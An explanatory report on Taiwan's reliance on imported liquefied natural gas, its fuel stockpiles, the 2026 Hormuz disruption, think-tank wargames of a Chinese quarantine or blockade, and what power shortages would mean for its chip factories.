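# Taiwan's dependence on imported gas, the risk of a blockade, and its chip factories

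## Taiwan's fuel supply and how long its gas stocks last

Taiwan is an island of about 24 million people off the coast of China, which claims it as Chinese territory. Its factories make more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced computer chips, including those that run artificial intelligence. The factories need electricity around the clock, and Taiwan makes most of its electricity from fuel that arrives by ship. About 96 percent of its energy comes from abroad. If China stopped the ships, the power stations that burn imported fuel would have to rely on stocks. Taiwan makes more electricity from gas than from any other fuel, but keeps the smallest stock of it.

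Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to about −162°C, which turns it into a liquid that can be shipped and stored in tanks. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. In a quarantine, Chinese law-enforcement vessels would inspect or divert ships bound for Taiwan, and Beijing would present this as a domestic police matter. In a blockade, China would use or threaten military force to stop ships from reaching the island, which is legally an act of war. Two state-owned companies run most of the system that a quarantine or blockade would disrupt. CPC, the oil and gas company, imports the LNG. Taipower, the electricity company, generates power, buys more from private producers and delivers it.

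### The electricity mix

In 2025 natural gas supplied 48 percent of Taiwan's electricity, coal 35 percent, renewables 13 percent and nuclear power 1 percent. These figures are from *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that has also run wargames of a blockade. Domino Theory's *The Price of Taiwan’s Energy Dependence* puts gas above 50 percent and coal at 26.6 percent.

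The government chose to rely on gas. Under President Tsai Ing-wen, in office from 2016 to 2024, it set a target for 2025 of 20 percent renewables, 30 percent coal and 50 percent gas. Burning less coal would reduce air pollution and carbon emissions, and Tsai's party wanted to close the nuclear plants as their licences ran out. The last reactor stopped in May 2025. Wind and solar power were supposed to replace much of the lost output, but they ran into disputes over land and fishing grounds and fell well short. Gas, which emits less than coal and does not depend on the weather, made up the difference. The new target for 2030 is 30 percent renewables, 20 percent coal and 50 percent gas, so meeting it would not make the island less dependent on LNG.

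### From the gas field to the power station

Four countries supplied most of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG) in 2025: Qatar (33.7 percent), Australia (33.5 percent), the United States (9.9 percent) and Papua New Guinea (7.9 percent), according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, a memo by Simorre (2026) for the French institute Ifri. Producers pipe the gas to a plant on the coast, chill it into a liquid with about one six-hundredth of the volume, and load it onto tankers with heavily insulated tanks. Ships from Qatar leave the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, cross the Indian Ocean and reach Taiwan through the sea lanes of Southeast Asia.

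Taiwan receives the liquefied gas at three terminals, near Kaohsiung in the south, at Taichung in the middle and at Datan in the northwest. All three are on the west coast, facing China. Pumps move the liquid from the ship into large insulated tanks that keep it cold. When power stations need fuel, the terminal warms the liquid, usually with seawater, to turn it back into gas, a step called regasification. The gas then travels by pipeline to the power stations, which burn it in turbines.

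A trader told S&P Global (2026), a market-data company, that Taiwan needs about seven gas cargoes a month to replace its Qatari supply. If Qatar provides a third of Taiwan's gas, the island needs a little over 20 cargoes a month in total, or about two every three days.

LNG is harder to store than coal, which can sit in the open for weeks, or oil, which keeps in an ordinary steel tank. It needs a tank that holds it at −162°C, and because no insulation is perfect, a little boils off every day and the operator has to use the vapour or chill it again. The tanks also need a deep-water berth and regasification equipment beside them. *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront*, published by the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan (AmCham), reports that Taiwan's terminals already run close to capacity. In it, Randy Tsai, who co-chairs AmCham's energy committee, says LNG infrastructure can take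 six to eight years to build. At Datan, the newest of Taiwan's three terminals, the builders had to move the terminal about 1.2 kilometres further out to sea to spare the algal reefs.

### Days of cover

The usual measure of a fuel stock is days of cover: the usable stock divided by normal daily use. Taipower burned 18,388 million cubic metres of gas in 2025, or about 50 million a day. Eleven days of cover for its power stations therefore means about 550 million cubic metres of gas, which as a liquid would fill roughly five large tankers. (The national stock has to be larger, since private power stations, factories and households draw on the same tanks.)

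At half the normal rate of use, 25 million cubic metres a day, the same stock would last 22 days. But gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, so halving its use would remove about a quarter of the island's power unless other fuels made up the difference.

Arrivals matter in the same way as consumption. What empties the tanks is the gap between use and deliveries, so a more general version of the sum is

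days until empty = stock ÷ (daily use − daily deliveries).

An 11-day stock of gas lasts 11 days with no deliveries, 22 days if half the usual ships get through, and 33 days if only a third of the supply is lost and not replaced.

Published figures for Taiwan's gas stock range from eight to 14 days, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the legal minimum with the amount actually in storage. Importers had to hold at least eight days' supply in 2024. The minimum is now 11 days and will be 14 from 2027, as Chen Chung-hsien of Taiwan's Energy Administration confirmed in an interview relayed by the Taipei Times. Domino Theory's figure for the reserve, "between eight and 11 days", matches the old and current minimums. CSIS puts the actual stock at 12 days. Other estimates of 10 days need not conflict with these figures, because the stock rises whenever a tanker unloads, and the same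 amount of gas lasts fewer days in a hot summer, when air conditioning increases demand. For a rough calculation, 11 days is a reasonable figure.

Taiwan's stocks of other fuels would last much longer than its gas. It holds about 40 days of coal, against a legal minimum of 30, and about 140 days of crude oil. The oil would help less with electricity than the size of the stock suggests, because few of Taipower's power stations could burn more fuel oil than they do now. In 2025 Taipower burned under a million kilolitres of it, compared with 21.6 million tonnes of coal. Because of the coal, Taiwan would still have some electricity if its gas ran out. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a Taiwanese public think tank, estimates that all the stockpiles and renewables together could sustain the island for more than 40 days without imports.

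Japan and South Korea have gas stocks that would last longer than Taiwan's, though sources differ on how much longer. The Taipei Times, citing Bloomberg, gives Japan about three weeks and says South Korea can store at least 52 days' worth. AmCham Taiwan gives both countries between 14 and 20 days. The South Korean figures can both be right, because 52 days is what the tanks can hold, which is usually more than what they do hold. On the lower estimates, Taiwan is a few days behind, and the 14-day rule would bring it level with the bottom of the range.

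### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 Taiwan suddenly lost its largest gas supplier, Qatar. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iranian attacks also damaged Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar liquefies its gas, and disabled about 17 percent of the country's LNG capacity. QatarEnergy, the state producer, declared force majeure, which excuses a seller from its contracts when events beyond its control prevent delivery. Wood Mackenzie's *The Strait of Hormuz closure pressures LNG spot prices* estimates that the closure removed 19 percent of the world's LNG exports.

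Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's LNG, enough to generate some 16 percent of its electricity. The last prewar cargoes from Qatar reached Taiwan around the middle of March. By then the Ministry of Economic Affairs had already found substitutes for 22 Qatari shipments due in March and April, or 11 a month, compared with the trader's figure of seven.

The United States provided the largest recorded increase, delivering 1.33 million tonnes between March and May, against 0.44 million in the same months of 2025. Canada, a new supplier, sent 0.36 million tonnes between February and May, and Cameroon sent its first cargo since 2023. More gas also came from Australia. S&P Global, which collected these figures, found that no Qatari cargo reached Taiwan in April or May. Qatar had delivered 1.81 million tonnes in the first quarter, so the two missing months amount to about 1.2 to 1.4 million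 tonnes. The extra American gas and the Canadian and Cameroonian cargoes add up to about 1.3 million tonnes, close to the missing Qatari supply, although the periods do not line up exactly.

CPC bought many of the replacements as spot cargoes, which are shiploads sold at the current market price, outside long-term contracts. One trader estimated that by late May CPC had bought between 12 and 24 of them for delivery up to September. Taiwan needed about 45 replacements over that period, at seven a month. Those purchases would fill a quarter to a half of the gap, so Taiwan had to cover the rest through other deals with suppliers, gas from other buyers, or burning less gas.

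Japan and South Korea were among those fellow buyers. Some of the cargoes that went to Taiwan had been bound for one of the two, and Simorre writes that the governments reportedly coordinated the changes. CSIS describes "mutual assistance" that CPC negotiated with Japanese and South Korean importers. It is unclear how many cargoes were redirected or what Taiwan owes in return. Both countries could spare some gas, at least in the spring. South Korea had bought only 14.9 percent of its LNG from Qatar in 2025, according to S&P Global, and Japan could rely on its nuclear plants. Both also need Taiwanese chips. IntelliNews' *Taiwan secures LNG supply assurances from a ‘major’ country* reported that in April a minister of a major producing country, which Taiwan did not name, also offered to meet any additional need on request.

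The benchmark price for spot LNG in Northeast Asia rose from $10 or $11 per million British thermal units in late February to more than $25 in early March, and stayed mostly between the high teens and the low twenties through May. The ministry expected CPC's additional costs to reach about $6.5 billion by June or July. CSIS's much smaller figure, $620 million, covers only spot LNG, while the ministry's total includes oil. In April CPC raised the price of gas for power stations by 41.58 percent, and Taipower put its own extra bill at about $315 million a month. Very little of this reached consumers. The government held electricity prices down, with local elections due in November, and proposed a supplementary budget of $19.8 billion, nearly 70 percent of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. CPC was still absorbing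 part of the cost in December, when it froze gas prices although they should have risen under the official formula, according to 台灣好新聞's *應國際情勢穩國內物價 中油：12月份國內天然氣價格凍漲* (2026).

Coal played a smaller part. In March the ministry said there was no need to burn more, but in early April it asked for a "temporary" increase at Mailiao, a coal-fired power station on the west coast. Taiwan also had retired coal units at the Hsinta plant, about 2.1 gigawatts by Simorre's count, but in April it was still keeping them in reserve and paying for gas instead.

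There is no sign that any fab lost power. The ministry said in May that Taiwan had seen no shortage of electricity or oil since the war began, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). On 24 November CPC said that oil and gas stocks were above the legal minimum and that it had secured supplies through the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2027, according to sabrina (2026), in *台灣中油已提前採購並調度 至明（116）年春節國內油氣供應無虞*. Both statements come from people responsible for the supply, who have every reason to sound calm, but power cuts would be hard to hide for nine months in an industry this closely watched. TSMC, the largest chipmaker, said in April that it saw "no significant impact", but it was referring to helium, which the fabs also buy from Qatar, and not to electricity.

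Qatari supply has still not returned to normal. In June CPC thought that shipments might resume from early September if the strait reopened, according to Liu (2026) in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, but the strait stayed closed. Qatar exported 18 LNG cargoes between the start of the war and the end of August, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026). At least 20 shipments then passed through the strait between early September and 20 October, according to Sergie (2026) in *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge*. It is unclear whether any of them went to Taiwan. On 5 December the head of QatarEnergy, Saad al-Kaabi, said that the company would keep extending force majeure while the disruption to shipping lasted, according to Kommersant's *Катар предупредил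 о продлении ограничений на поставки СПГ* (2026). Kaabi had earlier said that normal operations could resume within weeks of the strait reopening, but that two damaged production lines could take three years to repair, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (2026).

### Why a blockade is a different problem

Taiwan lost a third of its gas for most of a year and apparently kept every fab running, but this doesn't show that it could do the same in a blockade. The disruption was some 6,000 kilometres away, and the sea around Taiwan stayed open, so any tanker whose cargo CPC could buy, borrow or swap was free to sail to a Taiwanese terminal and unload. CPC had to find gas and pay for it, and it could do both because Taiwan is rich and has friendly neighbours.

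A blockade would leave the world's gas supply largely intact but stop ships from completing the last stretch of the route to Taiwan. Offering more money would not help much if shipowners refused to make the trip, and Japan and South Korea could not hand over cargoes that were unable to reach the island. Taiwan would also not have the warning it had in March, when tankers already at sea gave it about two weeks before Qatari deliveries stopped. Morgan Stanley estimated at the time that Taiwan had another few weeks of gas on its way by ship, but a blockade would keep such shipments from arriving.

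The Hormuz closure hardly tested the stockpile either. With a third of deliveries lost, an 11-day stock would have lasted about 33 days even without replacements, and CPC found replacements within weeks. The closure therefore didn't show how the system operates when stocks are low and no shipments are on the way.

Taiwan also plans to buy gas from more suppliers. CPC may buy 6 million tonnes a year from a project in Alaska, from 2032 at the earliest, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan plans to buy liquefied natural gas from Alaska pipeline project* (2026). Qatar was sending a little over 7 million tonnes a year at the pace of early 2026. Alaskan gas would avoid Hormuz and the South China Sea, so it would be good protection against another war in the Gulf, but a blockade could still stop it from reaching Taiwan's terminals.

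## How a quarantine or blockade would cut electricity

China could stop fuel from reaching Taiwan with anything from coast guard inspections to missile strikes, and the milder methods might be enough. Only about two LNG tankers arrive every three days, so if China held up four, Taiwan would use up about half of an 11-day stock.

### From inspections to missiles

The mildest version is a quarantine run by the China Coast Guard. Chinese laws from 2021 give it broad powers to board and expel foreign ships in waters China claims. In *Maritime Protection of Taiwan's Energy Vulnerability*, a memo for the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), Arkan, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that Beijing would prefer this to a declared blockade, because white coast guard ships look less like an act of war than grey navy ships. China has about 225 large coast guard ships, almost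 400 navy ships and a maritime militia of more than 1,000 nominally civilian vessels. It has tried an inspection regime only once, for three days in April 2023, and only on Taiwanese ships sailing to and from the mainland. Taipei told the ships to refuse, and China did not repeat the attempt.

Other measures could pass for accidents or routine drills. Taiwan has only three LNG terminals, and China could close the sea near one for missile tests, or a ship could break down and block access to it. In November 2023 a Chinese vessel's malfunction halted an Australian LNG terminal for about ten days.

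Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, a CSIS study of 26 wargames, sorts the more forceful options into four levels:

1. Coast guard and militia crews board ships and take them to Chinese ports, without opening fire.
2. Submarines and mines sink ships outside Taiwan's territorial waters.
3. Missiles and aircraft openly attack merchant ships and their escorts at sea.
4. China also strikes Taiwan itself, including ports and power stations, and possibly American bases in Japan and Guam.

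The Chinese military has practised parts of a blockade. Its October 2024 exercise, Joint Sword-2024B, included a blockade drill. In April 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A simulated attacks on ports and energy sites, particularly LNG terminals. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) reports that defence analysts widely read such drills as rehearsals for an energy siege. The drills show what China is preparing for, but not that it could keep up a blockade for months. Arkan and colleagues call that ability "largely untested" and point out that Western navies have had trouble identifying the right ships in crowded waters.

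### How deliveries could stop before a shot

Shipowners need war risk insurance, which covers damage or detention in a conflict. Insurers set its price largely by a list of dangerous waters kept by the Joint War Committee in London. The committee tries to act early, and it listed Russian waters and parts of the Black Sea about three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. When it listed the Red Sea in late 2023, many shipping lines went around Africa. If it listed the waters around Taiwan, tankers bound for the island could not avoid them, because all the terminals are on the west coast. Owners would have to pay the higher premium or stay away.

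Premiums usually rise faster than losses. Cancian estimates that if 1 percent of ships are lost in a war zone, insurers charge 3 to 4 percent of a ship's value, and that commercial cover breaks down once losses approach 10 percent. Nearly all shipping contracts also contain a clause that ends the insurance automatically if any two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council start fighting. If the American navy fought Chinese forces to protect the tankers, the tankers would therefore lose their insurance. All the shipping experts CSIS interviewed expected commercial lines to obey a Chinese notice to stay out.

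Governments would then have to insure and run the ships themselves, and few LNG tankers would be available. Ordinary cargo ships are plentiful and easy to buy second-hand, but LNG tankers are specialised, mostly newer and in steady use, and they need trained crews. CSIS assumed that Taiwan would have two tankers under its own flag in 2028 and could buy at most one more a week. Five tankers carry roughly a week's supply. The rest of Taiwan's gas comes on other countries' ships. In 2024 Japanese-owned vessels delivered 36 percent, Greek ones 13 percent, and Qatari and Chinese ones 10 percent each, by Arkan and colleagues' count. Beijing could presumably withdraw the Chinese ships quickly and easily.

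### The CSIS wargames

The games are set in 2028 and begin when China declares a zone in which it may search, seize or attack ships. Taiwan and the United States have their own four levels of escalation. At the first level, Taiwan keeps its forces in or near its own waters, and at the second it attacks Chinese vessels that interfere with merchant ships. At the third, the United States joins the fighting, but only inside the zone, and at the fourth it also strikes elsewhere, including the Chinese mainland. In 21 of the games, CSIS staff fixed each side at one level and played 20 weekly turns. In the other five, outside experts could escalate or negotiate freely over three to five weeks.

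CSIS uses three sets of models, which it calls modules, to simulate each week. One calculates which merchant ships are available. Ordinary merchant ships go only as far as Japan, where crews move the cargo onto ships that Taiwan or the United States controls for the last leg to Taiwan. Another module calculates how many ships arrive, using probabilities for each encounter. For example, an American interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping an older cruise missile, so if a destroyer fires two, the missile has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting through.

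The last module calculates how much electricity Taiwan can generate from the cargo that arrives. Taiwan starts with roughly its present stocks of gas, coal and oil, and draws on them whenever deliveries fall short. Once a fuel runs out, the power stations that burn it produce only what that week's deliveries allow. The government can reduce demand by 4 percent with voluntary measures and another 5 percent with mandatory ones, and can move some fuel from industry to power stations. It can also let companies run private generators on oil, which adds about 6 percent of normal output. These generators matter because oil-fired power stations make up only 4.7 percent of Taiwan's generating capacity, according to Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On*.

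A rationing rule then divides the electricity among six groups of users. Chip and electronics production keeps its power until shortages threaten health and safety, while steel, construction materials and other industries lose theirs first. When electricity output falls to 60 percent of normal, most other factories run at about 60 percent of capacity. At 40 percent, chip and electronics makers lose 44 percent of their electricity so that homes can keep a minimum. At 20 percent, they get 8 percent of their normal supply, and nearly all production stops. The rule is an assumption about what a Taiwanese government would choose, and one facing angry voters without power at home might choose differently.

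### If nothing gets through

Before playing the games, CSIS calculated a "zero baseline", in which no cargo arrives at all. Gas would run out in about 10 days, coal in about seven weeks and oil in about 20 weeks. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Mark Cancian said that electricity would fall to 20 percent of normal in week 9, enough only for emergency services, and to 16 percent in week 26. The full study gives slightly different figures of 73 percent in week 3, 24 percent in week 9 and 17 percent in week 21. Food would last until about week 36.

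The 2025 electricity mix gives a result close to Cancian's 20 percent. Without gas (48 percent) and coal (35 percent), Taiwan would have 13 percent from renewables and about 6 percent from private generators, or 19 percent in all. The match is partly coincidental, because the model also includes Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which has since closed. The full study's 24 percent consists of roughly 6 from nuclear power, 6 from generators and 12 from renewables. Without the reactor, the total in week 9 would be about 18 percent. After the oil ran out, it would be 11 to 13 percent instead of 16 or 17.

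CSIS also tested a version in which Taiwan had two extra weeks of fuel and rationing plans ready. Severe cuts, including a halving of chip production, came in week 12 in that version. In a third version, Taiwan had followed its energy plans, with more renewables but also more gas, less coal and no nuclear power. In week 8 it had 18 percent of the electricity it needed, against about 75 percent in the other two versions. The extra renewables did not make up for replacing coal, which Taiwan stores in weeks' worth of supply, with gas, which it stores in days' worth.

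### When some ships get through

In the games themselves some cargo always left port, and the results depended mostly on who was fighting. These are six of the 21 fixed games, all without special preparation:

| China's method | Who resists | Electricity, as a share of normal or rationed demand |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding | Taiwan, near its own coast | Below 50 percent by week 9 |
| Boarding | Taiwan, attacking the boarders | Lowest point 61 percent; normal by week 14 |
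| Submarines and mines | Taiwan alone, using its full forces | About a third by week 10 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan and the US, inside the zone | 100 percent from week 7 |
| Missiles and aircraft against ships | Taiwan and the US, inside the zone | Down to 35 percent, then a full recovery |
| Attacks on Taiwan and its grid as well | Taiwan and the US, inside the zone | Zero in week 5; never above 10 percent afterwards |

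In wargames, Taiwan could defeat China's coast guard on its own if it was willing to shoot, but it could not defeat China's navy. In a game where Taiwan held its fire, only 13 percent of merchant ships got past the Chinese boarding parties. The players in that game saved seven LNG tankers for a single dash in week 19, but China seized five on the way in and the other two on the way out.

Electricity recovered from 35 percent in a game where American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys from Japan. The CSIS briefing puts losses at more than 100 merchant ships, and the full study counts 202 sunk or damaged beyond repair. The first convoy lost all five of its ships. Over 20 weeks the United States lost 25 warships and 206 fighter aircraft, while China lost 684 fighters and all 40 of its available submarines. The recovery depended on favourable assumptions. China left ships alone in Japanese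 and Taiwanese waters, so the convoys were exposed only on the crossing of about 70 miles from Japan's westernmost island. When Japan refused to let the Americans use its ports and bases for the operation, electricity was much lower because there were too few LNG tankers for the longer route. When Chinese missiles were more accurate, electricity fell to about 60 percent in week 7 and stayed near that level.

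In the last game in the table, plenty of cargo arrived, and non-energy imports were back to normal by week 11. The cargo did little for the electricity supply because China was bombing the grid faster than Taiwan could repair it. CSIS assumed that each ton of bombs removed 8.2 megawatts of capacity and that Taiwan could restore 3 percent of its total capacity a week. With half the damage and twice the repair speed, output never fell below 47 percent and recovered fully by week 20. The damage and repair rates are among the least certain numbers in the study, since CSIS based them on attacks in Ukraine and Iraq.

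### Slower pressure

CSIS's timeline starts when China declares the zone. In the second FDD memo, *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines*, Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen (2025) argue that Beijing would begin more quietly. They ran an exercise with a research centre at Taiwan's National Chengchi University, in which teams played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners.

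The Chinese team started by spreading rumours of blackouts, breaking into grid control systems and privately pressing Qatar to delay LNG deliveries. It also sent coast guard patrols around Taiwan. The players saw Qatar's decision as pivotal. Taiwan has since replaced the Qatari gas it lost when Hormuz closed, so pressure on Qatar looks like a weaker move now than it did in 2025. It would be harder to counter if China pressed Australia at the same time.

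In the second scenario of the FDD exercise, an undeclared quarantine nearly emptied Taiwan's gas tanks. The government told energy companies to halve electricity generation, kept power on for households and essential services, and cut off most industry, including chipmakers. The players expected the energy companies to be preparing to shut export factories by day 7. Fabs could lose power in the second week, while Taiwan still had plenty of coal. The CSIS model uses almost the opposite rationing rule, which keeps fabs running until coal runs out.

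The two studies also disagree about how much electricity would be left without gas. Singleton and colleagues expect a fall of 50 percent, which is what simple subtraction from the 2025 mix suggests. CSIS estimates that about 75 percent would remain. Much of the gap seems to come from CSIS's assumption that power stations would get fuel normally used elsewhere. About 23 percent of Taiwan's coal normally goes to industry and other users. If the power stations could burn that too, coal's share would rise from 35 to about 45 percent of normal output. Adding private generators brings the total to roughly 68 percent of normal output, which would meet 75 percent of demand if rationing cut demand by 9 percent. The higher estimate therefore requires coal-fired stations with spare capacity, companies willing to run their generators for months, and a public that complies with rationing.

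### How long Taiwan could hold out

Estimates of Taiwan's endurance vary widely because they assume different levels of use. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Eleven days of gas, at 48 percent of the mix, is worth about five days of Taiwan's full electricity supply. Forty days of coal, at 35 percent, is worth 14. Together they make 19 full days, and renewables add to this every day, so

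days until empty = 19 ÷ (share of normal electricity used − share from renewables).

| Electricity used | With renewables at 13 percent | With renewables at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of normal | 40 days | 63 days |
| 50 percent | 51 days | 95 days |
| A third | 93 days | about 570 days |

DSET, the Taiwanese think tank, estimates that fuel stocks would last more than 40 days, which is consistent with Taiwan cutting its use to about 60 percent of normal from the first day. CSIS assumes Taiwan would run at nearly full output until the gas runs out, which would keep factories open for two weeks but use up fuel that could have lasted longer. The stocks would last a year at a third of normal use only if renewables supplied about 28 percent of normal demand, which is more than double their 2025 share and close to the government's target for 2030.

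The longer estimates are also less reliable. Some of the stored LNG would boil off over three months. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so an average of 33 percent could mean much less in the evening. The table's figures also depend on Taiwan keeping its coal stock while it adds renewables, but the government does not plan to do both.

### Would China take the risk?

In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham conclude that a blockade would not be a "low-risk, low-cost option" for Beijing. Once Taiwan fought back, people died in every war game, and the losing side had a reason to escalate. When Taiwan attacked the boarding parties, China lost hundreds of coast guard and militia vessels within weeks and had to choose between giving up and sending its navy. Most teams were reluctant to escalate, but two of the five free-play games ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland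 and Chinese missiles hitting Guam. In another, the fighting led to a deal under which China and Japan jointly escorted ships to Taiwan.

A blockade would also interrupt China's own trade and give its neighbours a reason to side with Washington. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949 failed and helped bring about NATO. Blockading Taiwan would also be a poor way to start an invasion, because it would give everyone time to prepare.

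But the argument is weaker at the lowest levels of escalation. In the game where Taiwan kept its forces near its own coast, China stopped most of the ships without losing anyone. The Chinese team in the FDD exercise judged its opening campaign low-risk and sustainable because no government directly challenged it. China's losses would depend on whether Taiwan is willing to fire on coast guard ships, and on whether any other country would help Taiwan if the Chinese navy then joined in.

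At the CSIS launch, Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, doubted that a coalition would form easily. A Chinese takeover of Taiwan would threaten the security of many countries in the region, but a blockade might only force their ships onto a longer route. Australia is far away, she said, and even Japan might think it could stay out.

The FDD exercise gives her some support. In the opening scenario, Australia issued statements but did not fill the gap in Taiwan's gas supply, and Britain waited for others to speak first. The American team offered replacement gas in return for Taiwanese investment. Once the United States committed warships in the next scenario, Japan authorised limited deployments, and France, Germany and Italy considered sending up to six ships between them. However, the organisers had written the American intervention into that scenario,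 so it is little evidence of whether Washington would act. In the final scenario they ruled out American escorts, and the allies responded with sanctions planning, insurance subsidies and cyber teams while Taiwan rationed its electricity.

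## What a power shortage would do to the chip factories

A government short of fuel would have to decide how much electricity to leave for the chip industry, which already uses about a sixth of Taiwan's supply. The largest user, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), used about 28,800 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or million kilowatt-hours) worldwide in 2025. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, its factories in Taiwan used 2,940 GWh of renewable electricity, 11.4 percent of their total, which implies a total of about 25,800 GWh, or 71 GWh a day. CSIS puts TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity at 9 percent.

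Other chip companies together use about the same amount. Taipower expects the whole industry to use 52 TWh in 2026, 80 TWh in 2030 and 110 TWh in 2035 (CNA, *台電估今年半導體用電量520億度 2035年增至1100億度*, 2026), or 17, 24 and 30 percent of national consumption (TrendForce, *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years*, 2026). It also expects the industry to need 10.7 gigawatts in 2030 (鍾, *半導體2030年電力需求達1070萬瓩 台電公布未來十年布局*, 2026). Fabs run close to full load day and night, so 80 TWh spread evenly over the year is 9.1 gigawatts, or 85 percent of the 10.7 gigawatts needed.

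In its supply-and-demand report of June 2026, the economics ministry raised its forecast for growth in national electricity demand from 1.7 to 2.5 percent a year through 2035. In August the premier said the government would raise it again, according to the Taipei Times. Electricity use fell by 0.3 percent in 2025, although the economy grew by 8.76 percent. Steel and petrochemical plants had cut production, and typhoons kept the summer cooler, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth*. The ministry plans to meet the new demand with almost 26 gigawatts of additional thermal capacity, mostly gas-fired, so Taiwan will burn more LNG each day as the chip industry grows.

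### TSMC's share in 2030

Forecasts of TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity in 2030 range from 11 to 24 percent. In June 2024 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told shareholders to expect 11 or 12 percent, according to TMTPost's *TSMC Uses About 8% of Taiwan's Power* (2024). CSIS expects 15 percent. S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, published a figure of 23.7 percent in 2024. Zafar explains in *TSMC’s Growing Electricity Demand Could Stress Credit In 2030 Warns S&P* that this is the highest of S&P's scenarios, though Greenpeace later quoted it as a plain projection.

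In that scenario, TSMC ships 90 percent more wafers in 2030 than in 2023, and its electricity use rises from 23.2 to 79.4 TWh. The extra wafers alone would raise it to only about 44 TWh (23.2 × 1.9). To reach 79.4 TWh, TSMC would also have to use 80 percent more electricity per wafer. Such an increase was more plausible in 2024, because TSMC's consumption per layer of circuitry had just jumped from 27.7 to 40.5 kilowatt-hours as it began making 3-nanometre chips in volume. Consumption per layer then fell to between 34 and 38 kilowatt-hours in 2024 and 2025. Newer chips have more layers, so consumption per wafer could still rise, but an 80 percent increase looks unlikely.

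The 15 percent forecast is much better supported. TSMC's worldwide electricity use grew by about 12 percent a year between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, its Taiwanese fabs would use about 46 TWh in 2030. Taipower's forecasts imply a national total of about 333 TWh that year (80 ÷ 0.24), so TSMC's share would be 14 percent. In S&P's highest scenario, TSMC's use would have to grow by 25 percent a year, and the company alone would then use almost all the electricity Taipower expects the entire chip industry to need.

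### Why a fab cannot simply slow down

A fab builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted parts, clean the wafer and start again. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months, so a large fab holds tens of thousands of unfinished wafers at any moment.

The machines that do this work take roughly half of a fab's electricity, according to Eco-Business' *TSMC’s renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan’s AI chip advantage at risk*. Much of the rest runs the fans that push air through dust filters, the chillers that hold the temperature steady, and the pumps that supply purified water and maintain the vacuum inside the machines. Most of this equipment has to keep running even if the fab makes fewer chips, so a fab with half its usual power would make much less than half its usual output.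 If TSMC had to save electricity, it would do better to close some fabs and keep others at full power.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. They make their light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second in a vacuum. TechInsights' *Why the Strait of Hormuz is a Semiconductor Crisis Waiting to Happen* calls them "megawatt-class machines". TSMC has found a way to cut their peak power by 44 percent without losing output, but this saves at most 8 percent of the energy they use in a year.

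Even a very short power disturbance can do damage. The industry standard SEMI F47 requires chipmaking machines to keep working if the voltage drops to half its normal level for 0.2 seconds, or to 70 percent for half a second. A deeper or longer dip can stop a machine in the middle of a step and ruin the wafers inside. Wafers waiting between steps often survive, but some can wait only a few hours before their surface oxidises.

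In a longer outage, dust settles in the clean rooms, air leaks into the vacuum chambers and furnaces cool down. Engineers then have to clean and recalibrate the machines and run test wafers before production can resume. TSMC's fabs also cannot run safely without their electric scrubbers, which destroy toxic waste gases at 700 to 1,000°C.

### What past outages destroyed

Chipmakers have lost power often enough to give some idea of the damage.

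| Fab | Power cut | Reported damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Hwaseong, South Korea, December 2019 | About 1 minute | Millions of dollars, by press estimates | 2 to 3 days |
| Toshiba Memory and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | 13 minutes | About 6 exabytes of memory chips for Western Digital alone | About a month |
| TSMC, Tainan, April 2021 | About 7 hours | Some 30,000 wafers affected, by outside estimates | A few days |
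| Samsung, Austin, Texas, February 2021 | Several days | 71,000 wafers affected; $270 million to $360 million | About six weeks |

The length of a power cut does not reliably predict the loss it causes. A thirteen-minute cut disrupted the Yokkaichi plant for a month, while the fab in Tainan recovered from a seven-hour cut within days, partly because diesel backup kept essential systems running.

The Austin case is closest to what rationing would look like. The local utility told Samsung to shut down during a winter storm, and although the company had some time to prepare, it needed about six weeks to get back to normal. Samsung was restarting only one site and had outside help, whereas an island-wide shutdown would leave dozens of Taiwanese fabs needing the same specialists and spare parts at once, so their recovery may take longer. If a fab had lost all its unfinished wafers, customers would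 wait about three months after production resumed for its first new chips.

### What on-site generators can carry

Chip factories have two kinds of backup power. Batteries or flywheels take over at once and last for seconds or minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators supply the systems that protect people and equipment, such as exhaust treatment, alarms, controls and some of the cooling. They can prevent a dangerous shutdown and save some wafers, but they cannot keep normal production running.

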